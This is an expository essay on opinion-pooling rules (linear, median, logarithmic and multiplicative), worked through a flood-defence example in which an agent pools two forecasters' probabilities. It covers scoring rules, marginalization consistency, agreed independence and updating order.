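# Linear, logarithmic and other opinion pools for agents acting on group forecasts

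## The pooling rules and a worked case

An opinion pool is a rule that turns several forecasters' probabilities into one set of probabilities. One is needed whenever somebody has to act on forecasts that disagree. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, begin with a panel of climate experts who must give a government a single report. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the examples of a meteorologist whose weather models disagree about a hurricane and three neural networks that classify the same animal pictures with different degrees of confidence. Both the forecasters and the agent that acts on the pooled figure may be people or models. Most people first think of averaging the numbers, but several other rules also have some claim to be the sensible one, and Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), warn that no single rule works for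 every occasion.

### Ana, Ben and the river

An agent decides on flood defence for two people, Ana and Ben, who are both its principals (the people it acts for) and its forecasters (the people whose probabilities it pools). A gauge measures the height of the river. Exactly one of three outcomes will occur (the case ignores floods with a low gauge reading), and Ana and Ben assign them probabilities as follows.

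| | Gauge high, flood | Gauge high, no flood | Gauge low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to one because the outcomes are exclusive and exhaustive. The probability of a broader event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that make it up, so Ana gives a high gauge a probability of 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, and Ben gives it 0.20. They also disagree about how likely a flood is if the gauge is high. Ana's conditional probability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1.

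The agent lays sandbags if the pooled probability of a flood exceeds 0.25, and evacuates if it exceeds 0.60. Such thresholds come from costs. For example, 0.25 makes sense if laying the bags costs a quarter of the damage they would prevent, because at any higher probability the expected saving exceeds the cost. The agent would evacuate if it used only Ana's forecast, and do nothing if it used only Ben's.

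### Odds, evidence and scores

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). Ana's 0.72 for a flood gives odds of 18 to 7, and Ben's 0.02 gives odds of 1 to 49. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.94 for Ana and −3.89 for Ben. They are zero for an even chance and approach minus infinity as the probability nears 0 and infinity as it nears 1, so a small change in probability near either end can change the log-odds substantially. Moving from 0.02 to 0.01 changes them about as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.33.

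The reason for bothering with this scale is Bayes' rule, the standard account of learning from evidence. A person who learns that E is true replaces the old probability of X with the old conditional probability of X given E, which is P(X and E)/P(E). If the gauge turned out to be high, Ana would divide 0.72 by 0.80 and move to 0.9 for a flood, while Ben would divide 0.02 by 0.20 and move to 0.1. An equivalent version multiplies odds:

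new odds of X = old odds of X × (probability of E if X is true ÷ probability of E if X is false)

Neyman's example is a disease that one person in a thousand has, with a test ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 1 to 999 up to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about one per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and that amount measures the strength of the evidence.

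Judging a forecaster takes more than one event. A forecaster is calibrated if about three in ten of the events they assign a probability of 0.3 happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if a river floods one year in ten, a person who answers 0.1 every year is calibrated without knowing which years are more likely to flood.

Scoring rules do better, because they grade each forecast against what happened and also reward forecasters for telling the outcomes apart. But some scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Neyman imagines a forecaster, Skylar, who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1, and who is paid the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports her beliefs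 honestly, but 0.70 if she says sunshine is certain.

The Brier score removes the temptation. It is the squared error of the forecast: take the gap between each probability and what happened (one for the outcome that occurred, zero for the others), square the gaps and add them up. Lower is better. Write p for the forecaster's real belief and x for the report, and the expected score comes to

sum of (x − p)² + (1 − sum of p²)

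The second part does not depend on the report at all, and the first is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. Skylar expects a penalty of 0.46 if she is honest and 0.60 if she declares sunshine certain. (With two outcomes the full sum is twice the squared error on the event itself. Some writers publish the halved figure, so Brier scores from different places may need converting.)

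The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and here higher is better. It too gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. It is distinctive in how severely it penalizes confident mistakes. If the flood came, Ana would score −0.33 and Ben −3.91, and a forecaster who had given the flood a probability of zero would score minus infinity. Neyman recommends it where the difference between a low probability and an extremely low one matters.

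Scoring rules with this property are called "proper". They guarantee honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score, and Ben may also care whether the agent spends money on sandbags.

### What the pool is for

Choosing a pooling rule well requires saying what the pooled number is for. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* credits French with distinguishing, in 1985, the expert problem, the group decision problem and the textbook problem. In the expert problem, a decision maker consults several experts, while in the group decision problem, the group itself must decide. In the textbook problem, as *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* describes it, an analyst uses judgements that experts made for another decision or for none in particular. *Combining Probability Distributions*, the classic review by Genest and Zidek (1986),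 deals mainly with forming a consensus and using experts, and covers group decisions only in part. For an agent with principals, a slightly different division is more useful: estimating the truth, summarising what the group thinks, and acting for the group.

When a pool is used to estimate the truth, only its accuracy matters, so it need not be fair to anyone. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an intelligence organisation whose head sees every report, while each officer sees only some. If the head and the officers all began with the same probabilities, Elkin and Pettigrew see no problem with a dictatorial pool, which always returns the head's probabilities and ignores the officers'. That pool would be absurd as a summary of opinion in the organisation.

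An accurate estimate can also lie outside the range of the individual views. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97 per cent confident about the dose of a drug and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 per cent confident. Christensen's intuition is that the first doctor should become more confident. If a pool of the two opinions returned 99 per cent, that might be an excellent estimate, but it would misreport what the doctors think.

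Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which the members adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they adopt only hypothetically when representing the group or acting on its behalf. Ana and Ben need only a compromise. Ana can go on believing that the flood will happen while accepting that the agent works from a different number. But because the agent is responsible to both of them, each must be able to accept how it reached that number, and this requirement may conflict with accuracy. If Ben had by far the better record, accuracy would favour giving his forecast much more weight, whereas a procedural standard might require equal weight for both.

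Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. They argue that epistemic grounds support the log pool when the forecasters share their information and the multiplicative pool when each has private information. Their argument rests on axioms, general conditions that a good rule ought to meet, so it is only as strong as those conditions. It does not settle which rule scores best on actual forecasts.

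### Four rules

Suppose there are n forecasters, and forecaster i gives outcome x the probability pᵢ(x). Two of the rules also need a weight wᵢ for each forecaster. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and they usually reflect how much the person doing the pooling trusts each forecaster.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

linear pool of x = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

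With equal weights, Ana and Ben's pool is:

- flood: (0.72 + 0.02)/2 = 0.37
- gauge high, no flood: (0.08 + 0.18)/2 = 0.13
- gauge low: (0.20 + 0.80)/2 = 0.50

The pooled probabilities sum to one without normalization. Merging outcomes before pooling also gives the same result as merging them afterwards, a property called marginalization consistency. Dietrich and List trace the rule to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group whose members agree on what they want and disagree only about the probabilities. Ana and Ben are such a group as long as both accept the agent's two thresholds.

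Giving a forecaster less weight moves the average away from that forecaster's estimate. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and their plain average is 0.5. If the third gets a weight of one fifth because they have not worked directly on polio, and the others get two fifths each, the weighted average falls to 0.46.

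The median is the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, or the mean of the two middle values if there is an even number of forecasts. With two forecasters it equals the ordinary average, so for Ana and Ben the median is 0.37, 0.13, 0.50. The two rules can differ when there are three or more forecasters. In Neyman's hurricane example, the weather models put the chance of a direct hit on Miami at 10, 25 and 70 per cent. The mean is 35 per cent and the median is 25. If the third forecast were 99 instead of 70, the mean would rise to about 45 and the median would stay at 25.

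That resistance to extreme reports is the median's main attraction. Its weakness is that with three or more outcomes, the medians may not add up to one. Suppose three forecasters each put 0.8 on a different outcome and 0.1 on the other two. Each outcome then has a median of 0.1, for a total of 0.3, so the agent has to rescale them to one third each.

The log pool, also known as the geometric pool, replaces the arithmetic mean with the geometric one and then rescales:

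log pool of x = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is whatever constant makes the results add up to one. With two forecasters and equal weights, each outcome gets the square root of the product:

- flood: √(0.72 × 0.02) = √0.0144 = 0.12
- gauge high, no flood: √(0.08 × 0.18) = √0.0144 = 0.12
- gauge low: √(0.20 × 0.80) = √0.16 = 0.40

These add up to 0.64, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.625. Neyman points out that odds make the calculation easier. Ana's probabilities are in the ratio 18 : 2 : 5 and Ben's are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 40. Multiplying them term by term gives 18 : 18 : 200, whose square roots are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 10, so the first two probabilities are each 3/16, or 0.1875.

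Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit the log pool to Bacharach's work of 1972 and 1975. Much of its appeal to theorists comes from external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. With two outcomes, the log pool amounts to averaging the forecasters' log-odds. If the forecasters start from a common probability and each adds some evidence, the pooled forecast is the one they would reach from that starting point with evidence of average strength. Whether the evidence should be averaged or added depends on how much of it the forecasters share. When they share little, the usual correction is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

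The log pool also gives a lot of weight to low probabilities. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a probability of 0.04 per cent, splitting the rest equally between the other two. A second person does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly established that the monster is under the third bed, yet the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98 per cent, while the log pool gives it about 94.6 per cent.

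Because the log pool multiplies probabilities, a single zero eliminates an outcome whatever the other forecasters think. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one forecaster, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define it only for forecasters who give every outcome a positive probability.

The multiplicative pool goes a step further and leaves out the root. It takes the product of the probabilities and rescales, so that each forecaster has an exponent of one:

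multiplicative pool of x = c × p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x)

For Ana and Ben, the products are 0.0144, 0.0144 and 0.16, which sum to 0.1888. Dividing each product by this sum gives about 0.076, 0.076 and 0.847.

Multiplicative pooling is older than the axioms that now support it. *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) shows that, for a single expert and a continuous quantity, a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and normalise. It then derives a simple multiplicative rule for several experts. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, call the two-outcome version "upco" and apply it to opinions of 0.4 and 0.8. It gives about 0.73, while the linear pool gives 0.6 and the log pool would give 0.62.

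The multiplicative pool differs most from the others when forecasters agree. If Ben had given the same numbers as Ana, the linear pool, the median and the log pool would all have returned Ana's 0.72 for a flood, while the multiplicative pool would have returned 0.92. The higher figure is reasonable if Ben reached 0.72 from separate evidence, but a serious mistake if Ben copied it from Ana.

Authors use the word "multiplicative" differently. Elkin and Pettigrew apply it to all rules that multiply powers of the probabilities, including their log pool. Dietrich and List also multiply by a fixed set of probabilities to represent background information; the version above is the case in which that set is uniform.

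### When the rule decides the act

Neither Ana nor Ben has changed an opinion, and both have equal weight throughout. Yet the agent's decision depends on the arithmetic.

| Rule | Gauge high, flood | Gauge high, no flood | Gauge low | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, median | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | Lay sandbags |
| Log pool | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.625 | Do nothing |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.847 | Do nothing |

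Both rules that multiply favour the low gauge because it is the only outcome that neither forecaster considers very unlikely. Ben has almost ruled out the flood, and Ana gives a low probability to a high river that stays within its banks. This kind of reasoning was clearly right in the monster example, because the two low numbers came from people who had looked under the beds. Ben's 0.02 deserves its large influence in the log pool if he has surveyed the banks, but if the figure is a hunch, it should not override Ana's forecast.

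The log pool's result depends heavily on Ben's 0.02 for a flood. If Ben had given the flood 0.05 and the high gauge without a flood 0.15, the log pool's flood probability would rise from 0.19 to 0.27 and the agent would lay the sandbags. Yet few people could say with confidence whether they believe something at 2 per cent or at 5. The same change moves the linear pool only from 0.37 to 0.385. The linear pool is instead vulnerable to high forecasts such as Ana's. With Ben at 0.02, Ana's probability of a flood would have to fall to 0.48 before the agent left the sandbags in the shed, so a forecaster who is easily alarmed can make the agent act often.

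Nor does the conflict depend on weighting the two exactly equally. Under the linear pool the agent lays sandbags once Ana's weight exceeds about 0.33. Under the log pool Ana's weight has to exceed about 0.58. Anywhere between those figures, the agent that averages will act and the agent that multiplies will not. (Some rules avoid the choice by returning a set of probabilities, here perhaps everything from 0.02 to 0.72, at the price of leaving the agent to decide how to act on a range.)

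Observers could not tell from what the river does next that the wrong pooling rule had been chosen. The pools' Brier scores for each possible outcome show this.

| Rule | If gauge high, flood | If gauge high, no flood | If gauge low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, median | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| Log pool | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Multiplicative pool | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.03 |

Each row has the best score in one column, so one of the rules will look right whatever happens. It would take many occasions to show which rule was wrong. If floods followed about 37 times in every hundred on which the reports looked like these, the log pool's 19 per cent would have been too low, and an agent using it would have laid sandbags too rarely. If they followed 19 times in a hundred, an agent that averaged would have laid sandbags unnecessarily. An agent can find out sooner whether the choice of rule matters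 by running every rule on the same reports before it acts and checking whether the action changes. That requires a record of what Ana and Ben each reported, because nobody can recover their separate views from a stored 0.37.

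## Choosing which outcomes to pool

Before an agent can apply any of these rules, it has to decide how finely to divide the possible outcomes. Ana and Ben gave probabilities for three outcomes, but the agent could have asked them only whether the gauge will read high or low, or asked about a dozen bands of river height. The linear pool gives an event the same probability on every list of outcomes that includes it, but under the log pool the probability can vary with the list by enough to change what the agent does.

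### Merging before and after

The log pool's probability for a high gauge depends on whether the agent merges outcomes before or after pooling. On the three-outcome list, the log pool gives 0.1875 to a flood and 0.1875 to a high gauge without one, so a high gauge gets 0.375. If the agent merges those two outcomes before pooling, Ana has 0.80 for high and 0.20 for low, and Ben has 0.20 and 0.80. The square root of the product of their probabilities is 0.40 for both high and low, so a high gauge gets 0.50 after normalizing. The linear pool gives a high gauge 0.50 either way, as 0.37 + 0.13 if the agent merges after pooling and as (0.80 + 0.20)/2 if it merges before.

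A pool has marginalization consistency if this order never matters. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities the forecasters give to that event. Dietrich and List credit McConway with proving in 1981 that the two requirements are equivalent. Merging outcomes does not alter anyone's probability of a high gauge, so if the pooled probability depends only on those probabilities, merging cannot change it. Conversely, if the order never matters, the agent can merge all outcomes into "high" and "not high" before pooling and get the same result. The pooled probability of "high" can then depend only on the probability each forecaster gives to that event.

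The log pool fails because it lowers an outcome's probability when forecasters disagree about how that outcome divides. Given a high gauge, Ana splits the probability 0.9 to 0.1 between flood and no flood, and Ben splits it 0.1 to 0.9. The square roots of the products for each part add up to √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. Splitting the high gauge multiplies its share by this factor, from 0.40 to 0.24, so its pooled probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.40) = 0.375. The factor is one when the forecasters agree about the split and below one otherwise, so splitting an outcome can never raise its pooled probability. The multiplicative pool is even more sensitive, giving a high gauge 0.50 on two outcomes and 0.15 on three, and it lowers the probability of a split outcome even when the forecasters agree about the split.

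In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan agree on the probability of rain but not on how heavy it will be. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. If the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the log pool gives no rain 0.50. If heavy and light rain are listed separately, it gives no rain about 0.515 (Elkin and Pettigrew print 0.52), even though both forecasters gave it 0.50. The log pool preserves agreement when the forecasters agree about every outcome, but agreement about one event doesn't guarantee that the pool will preserve it.

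The literature sometimes gets this wrong. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have language models bet on their own predictions and use the bets as weights in a pool. They write that the log pool "satisfies marginalization consistency". They give no definition there and cite Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), whose theorem is about the order of pooling and updating. In the standard sense of the term the claim is false, as the difference between 0.375 and 0.50 shows. The linear pool, which they also describe, is the one with this property. The error does not affect their results on incentives, which depend on how the models are paid, but it could mislead somebody who chose the log pool for a multiple-choice question and later merged some of the answers.

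### Why only averaging passes

Requiring marginalization consistency leaves few rules to choose from. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to return the forecasters' probabilities when they all agree. Dietrich and List call the result surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow a different formula for every event.

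The proof turns on the fact that probabilities add. Call three outcomes A, B and C. Write a for the list of the forecasters' probabilities of A, b for the list of their probabilities of B, and f for the function that turns such a list into a pooled probability, with a subscript because it might differ between events. The pooled probability of "A or B" has to equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B:

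f₍A or B₎(a + b) = f₍A₎(a) + f₍B₎(b)

C takes up whatever probability is left over, so a and b can vary freely as long as nobody's total exceeds one. Now let everyone give B a probability of zero. Unanimity preservation makes the pooled probability of B zero as well, so the formula for "A or B" must be the same as the formula for A. By the same argument it is the same as the formula for B, and all the events share a single f. That leaves f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and the only functions that satisfy this while staying between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. Unanimity preservation then makes the weights add up to one. (Without it, the agent could also mix in a fixed set of probabilities that belongs to none of the forecasters.)

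A rule that is not a weighted sum, such as the median, can give inconsistent probabilities. For the three forecasters who each put 0.8 on a different outcome, the median is 0.1 for A and 0.1 for B, which add up to 0.2. But their probabilities for "A or B" are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with a median of 0.9.

The argument needs a third outcome, C, so it does not apply when there are only two. Raising the probability of A then lowers the probability of the alternative by the same amount, so the agent cannot vary the two separately. Additivity requires only that the two pooled probabilities sum to one, and many nonlinear formulas satisfy this, including the log pool and, with an odd number of forecasters, the median. The theorem therefore gives an agent no reason to average if it only ever asks one yes-or-no question. Problems arise once the agent, or somebody using its figures, divides the "yes" into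 parts, because there are then at least three outcomes.

The theorem also rules out trusting different people about different events, which agents will often want to do. Suppose Ana reads the gauge for a living, and the agent gives her a weight of 0.8 on whether it will be high but 0.5 on everything else. The pooled probability of a high gauge is then 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68. But the two outcomes that make up this event still have pooled probabilities of 0.37 and 0.13, which sum to 0.50, so the three numbers cannot all belong to the same probability distribution.

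### When one opinion should bear on another

So the case for averaging depends heavily on whether eventwise independence is a good requirement. Elkin and Pettigrew defend it with the example of a group that has opinions about a coin toss and about whether the world's average temperature will reach a new record. However the group pools, its probability of heads should not depend on what its members think about the climate. Dietrich and List add a democratic reason, that members' opinions on an issue should determine the group's view of it, and a practical one, that a committee can work through a large problem one event at a time. It is also impossible to sway such a pool by adding outcomes to the list.

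A monster hiding under one of three beds is the obvious example on the other side. Two people have each checked a different bed, and their low figures for those beds are excellent evidence that the monster is under the third. A rule that uses only their forecasts for the third bed, which are both 49.98 per cent, returns 49.98 per cent.

Whether Ana and Ben resemble the people who looked under the beds depends on how they arrived at their probabilities. Suppose both think the strength of the banks is unrelated to the height of the river. Ana believes the banks would probably give way to a high river, and Ben believes they would probably hold. Their disagreement about the banks is then no evidence about the river, yet when the log pool is applied to three outcomes, this disagreement lowers the pooled probability of a high gauge from 0.50 to 0.375.

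This problem arises partly because the list of outcomes splits the high gauge by the state of the banks but doesn't split the low gauge. If the agent splits both, Ana's probabilities are 0.72, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02, and Ben's are 0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.72. The product of their probabilities is 0.0144 for every outcome, so the log pool gives each of the four outcomes 0.25, and the probability of a high gauge returns to 0.50.

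A careless split can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent leaves the high gauge as it was and divides the low gauge by its cause, either dry weather or an upstream dam holding back the water. If the gauge is low, Ana gives dry weather a probability of 0.95 as the cause, and Ben gives it 0.05. Splitting the low gauge this way is enough to make the agent lay sandbags, even though the reason for a low river has no bearing on that decision.

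| Outcomes on the list | Log pool: gauge high | Log pool: flood | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge high, gauge low | 0.50 | not listed | None possible |
| Flood, no flood | not listed | 0.186 | Do nothing |
| The original three | 0.375 | 0.1875 | Do nothing |
| High and low, each split by state of banks | 0.50 | 0.25 | Do nothing, but only just |
| The original three, with low split by cause | 0.58 | 0.29 | Lay sandbags |

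The linear pool gives a high gauge probability 0.50 and a flood 0.37, whatever other outcomes are on the list. This consistency matters a good deal to an agent whose list somebody drew up for convenience. But an agent with good reason to think its forecasters have evidence about the particular outcomes listed gives up too much by insisting on consistency.

### Pooling the premises

Dietrich and List also object that eventwise independence covers events nobody would think of as a single question. The pooled probability of "snow or wind" may depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for "snow or wind", not on their probabilities for snow and for wind. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2013), they propose applying the requirement only to basic events. The agent pools the probabilities of these events, which serve as premises, then uses the results to derive the probabilities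 of compound events. To find the probability of rain and heat together, for instance, it pools the forecasters' probabilities of rain and of heat separately, then combines the results using an estimate of how the two are correlated. That estimate could be a pool of the correlations implied by the forecasters' probabilities.

For Ana and Ben, the natural premises are that the gauge will read high and that the banks would give way if it did. With equal weights, both the linear pool and the log pool combine 0.80 and 0.20 into 0.50, and do the same for 0.90 and 0.10. If the agent accepts Ana and Ben's shared view that the two premises are unrelated, the probability of a flood is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. This equals the agent's threshold but does not exceed it, so the agent does not lay the sandbags. It did lay them when it averaged the flood probabilities directly.

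Averaging whole forecasts makes sense if the agent thinks that either Ana or Ben is right about everything but cannot tell which. The figures 0.72 and 0.02 are then equally likely to be right. Pooling the premises makes sense if Ana could be right about the river while Ben is right about the banks. It also lets the agent give each of them more weight on their own subject. With a weight of 0.8 for Ana on the gauge and 0.8 for Ben on the banks, the pooled probabilities of the premises are 0.68 and 0.26, and the probability of a flood is about 0.18.

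Dietrich and List concede that no formal test can identify the basic events, because one can just as well build the "basic" events out of the others. They suggest a linguistic test instead, in which an event is basic if a natural sentence describes it without "and", "or" or "not". "It will rain or it will snow" doesn't qualify because it contains "or". They count "CO2 emissions cause global warming" as basic because it states a causal link, and the same reasoning would include "the banks would give way to a high river". Forecasters may still disagree about which events are basic, and choosing different ones as premises can give different answers.

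Some of the old restrictions also return when premises are logically connected. If everyone is certain that one premise implies another, using separate weights for each could make the first more probable than the second in the pool, which is impossible when the first implies the second. In Dietrich and List's climate example, the premises are that CO2 is above some threshold, that CO2 above that threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free, and that Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two together imply the third. Dietrich and List prove that if the pool must also preserve any unanimous certainty that one premise implies another, it has to be linear on all three, with the same set of weights for each premise. Pools have the most freedom to use other rules when the premises have little to do with each other.

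### A coin, the weather and a sure loss

In the river case, averaging creates a connection between the river's height and the banks that neither Ana nor Ben believes in. Many people find this feature of the linear pool disturbing. Ana and Ben each think the banks are equally likely to give way whatever the height of the river. Yet in their linear pool, the probability that the banks give way is 0.50 in general and 0.37/0.50 = 0.74 given a high gauge.

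The size of the effect follows from a little algebra. If two forecasters both regard X and Y as unrelated, and the first has weight w, then in their linear pool

P(X and Y) − P(X) × P(Y) = w(1 − w) × (their difference on X) × (their difference on Y)

For the river and the banks this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, the gap between 0.37 and 0.25. The connection disappears only if one forecaster has all the weight or the two agree about X or about Y. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner.

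Elkin and Pettigrew argue that a group can lose money this way. Bill thinks a biased coin will land heads with probability 0.25 and that it will rain with probability 0.7. Sue's figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Both think the coin and the weather are independent, so each multiplies to find the probability of a combination. Their linear pool gives 0.425 for heads and 0.55 for rain. The group can then find the probability of each combination either by averaging Bill's and Sue's figures for it or by multiplying the pooled probabilities. For heads with rain, averaging Bill's 0.175 and Sue's 0.24 gives 0.2075, while multiplying 0.425 by 0.55 gives about 0.234. Each method gives a fair price for a bet that pays $1,000 if the combination comes up.

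| Bet on | Averaged price | Multiplied price |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, rain | $207.50 | $233.75 |
| Tails, rain | $342.50 | $316.25 |
| Heads, dry | $217.50 | $191.25 |
| Tails, dry | $232.50 | $258.75 |

A bookmaker buys all four bets from the group, paying the averaged price for heads with rain and tails without rain, and the multiplied price for the other two. The group takes in $947.50. Exactly one combination must occur, so the group always pays out $1,000 and loses $52.50.

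Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that a responsible group would want a pool that preserves agreed independence. The bets support a weaker conclusion, because an agent that uses either column consistently is safe from them. If Bill and Sue sold all four bets at the averaged prices, or all four at the multiplied prices, they would take in exactly $1,000. They lose only because they price two combinations from one column and two from the other, and the bookmaker picks the cheaper entry in each row.

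However, the averaged column is not sensible just because it is safe from the bookmaker. An agent that used it would lower its probability of heads from 0.425 to about 0.38 on hearing that it had rained. Rain counts in favour of Bill, who expected it and also expects tails, so the change is defensible only if Bill's skill with the weather extends to coins. Lehrer and Wagner thought the connections that averaging creates were harmless because nobody would take much interest in them. Dietrich and List think that agreed independence deserves protection only when it is grounded in causes, not when it is a coincidence in the numbers. The independence of the coin and the weather would qualify, so the agent should pool the probabilities for each separately and multiply the results.

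Switching to another standard rule does not solve the problem in general, because no linear, log or multiplicative pool preserves every agreed independence unless it is dictatorial. The log pool does keep the coin and the weather independent on the four combinations in the table. But the dependence would return if the agent split "heads, rain" into heavy and light rain and Bill and Sue disagreed about the split.

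### Fixing the list

An agent should list separately each outcome that would change its decision. If it is deciding whether to use sandbags, for example, it has to separate floods from everything else. The list should also reflect the forecasters' reasons. If Ana and Ben have separate information about the river and the banks, the agent should either list every combination of river and bank conditions or pool the two as premises. It should leave out distinctions that matter neither to the decision nor to the evidence, such as the cause of a low river.

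Each outcome on the list needs a test that anyone could apply afterwards, such as a gauge height and a date, and exactly one outcome must come true. For a quantity, the agent can set the bands itself and ask each forecaster for the probability of each band. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with eight experts about the flow of steel through the American economy, recommends this where possible over asking experts to name their own cut-off points. People seem to find it easier, and it gives everyone the same list. But very narrow bands encourage forecasters to answer zero, and in a log pool a single zero makes the pooled probability of that band zero, whatever the other forecasters answered.

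The agent should settle the list of outcomes before anyone reports, and collect probabilities at the finest level it might need. It can add probabilities together later, but it can't split Ben's 0.20 for a high gauge into 0.02 and 0.18 without asking him. The record should contain the list, the date, each forecaster's figures, the pooling rule, the weights, and any premises or assumptions of independence. For Ana and Ben, the agent keeps the three original outcomes because they gave figures for those. It should note beside the log pool's 0.1875 for a flood that listing the state of the banks under both gauge readings would give 0.25.

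The agent can detect most signs of a bad list before the river rises. It can merge two outcomes, or split one, and see whether the pooled probability of a flood crosses a threshold. It can look for events on which all the forecasters agree but the pool gives a different number, as with Rodrigo and Stefan, though this is a warning only if the forecasters were using the same information. It can also check whether pooling makes events dependent that every forecaster considers independent, and whether two parts of its calculations use different probabilities for the same combination of events. The agent may discover one fault only afterwards, when something happens that fits no entry on the list. For Ana and Ben's list, that would be a flood while the gauge still reads low.

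## Updating the pool when new evidence arrives

Suppose the river gauge reads high after the agent has pooled Ana's and Ben's forecasts. The agent can apply Bayes' rule to the pooled forecast, or it can wait for Ana and Ben to update their own forecasts and then pool those. Under the linear pool, the two procedures give different answers, and whether the agent evacuates depends on which one it uses.

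Updating the linear pool gives a flood probability of 0.37/0.50 = 0.74, which is above the evacuation threshold. If Ana and Ben update first, their forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50, so the agent lays sandbags but does not evacuate anyone. The log pool gives 0.50 in either order. Before the update, it assigned 0.1875 to each of the two high-gauge outcomes, so they are equally likely once the agent rules out a low gauge. Pooling the updated forecasts also gives 0.50, because √(0.9 × 0.1) is 0.3 for both flood and no flood.

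| Rule | Update the pool | Pool the updated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, median | 0.74, evacuate | 0.50, lay sandbags |
| Log pool | 0.50, lay sandbags | 0.50, lay sandbags |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.50, lay sandbags | 0.50, lay sandbags |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the forecasts and then updating always gives the same result as updating them and then pooling. The name comes from Madansky's 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which proposes that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. An agent that drops from an implied 0.74 to 0.50 does not meet this standard.

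Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend the standard betting argument for Bayes' rule to groups. In the river case, the agent averages the forecasts before the gauge reading and averages the updated forecasts after it. Before the reading, a bookmaker sells the agent a bet for $740, which the agent considers fair. The bet pays $1,000 if the flood comes and is refunded if the gauge reads low. If the gauge reads high, the agent now values the bet at only $500, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price, leaving the agent $240 worse off. Also before the reading, the bookmaker sells the agent, for $120, a bet that pays $240 if the gauge reads high, which is fair at a probability of 0.50. With both bets, the agent loses $120 whatever the gauge reads. It could have avoided the loss by updating its first average on the reading instead of averaging again, so the argument counts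 against repeated averaging, not against averaging once.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a reason that doesn't involve betting. Suppose a company's board is liable for an injury if the probability it assigned to that injury was above some threshold. An investigator who reconstructs the board's probability from its members' probabilities might find the board liable when pooling before updating, but not when updating before pooling. Someone reviewing whether the agent should have evacuated could face the same problem. Someone who controls when evidence is released could also time it to get the result they want.

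### Events and likelihoods

External Bayesianity has two forms, and a rule can pass one and fail the other. The event form concerns news that rules out some of the listed outcomes, as a high reading rules out a low gauge. For any forecasts p₁, …, pₙ and any event E to which everyone gives a positive probability, it requires that

pool of (p₁ given E, …, pₙ given E) = (pool of p₁, …, pₙ) given E

A lot of evidence isn't on the list. Suppose that after the gauge reads high, an engineer reports water seeping through the bank, and Ana and Ben agree that such a report is three times as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't. A likelihood function L describes evidence of this kind. It gives each outcome x a number L(x), the probability of the evidence if x is true, and Bayes' rule becomes

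new probability of x = c × old probability of x × L(x)

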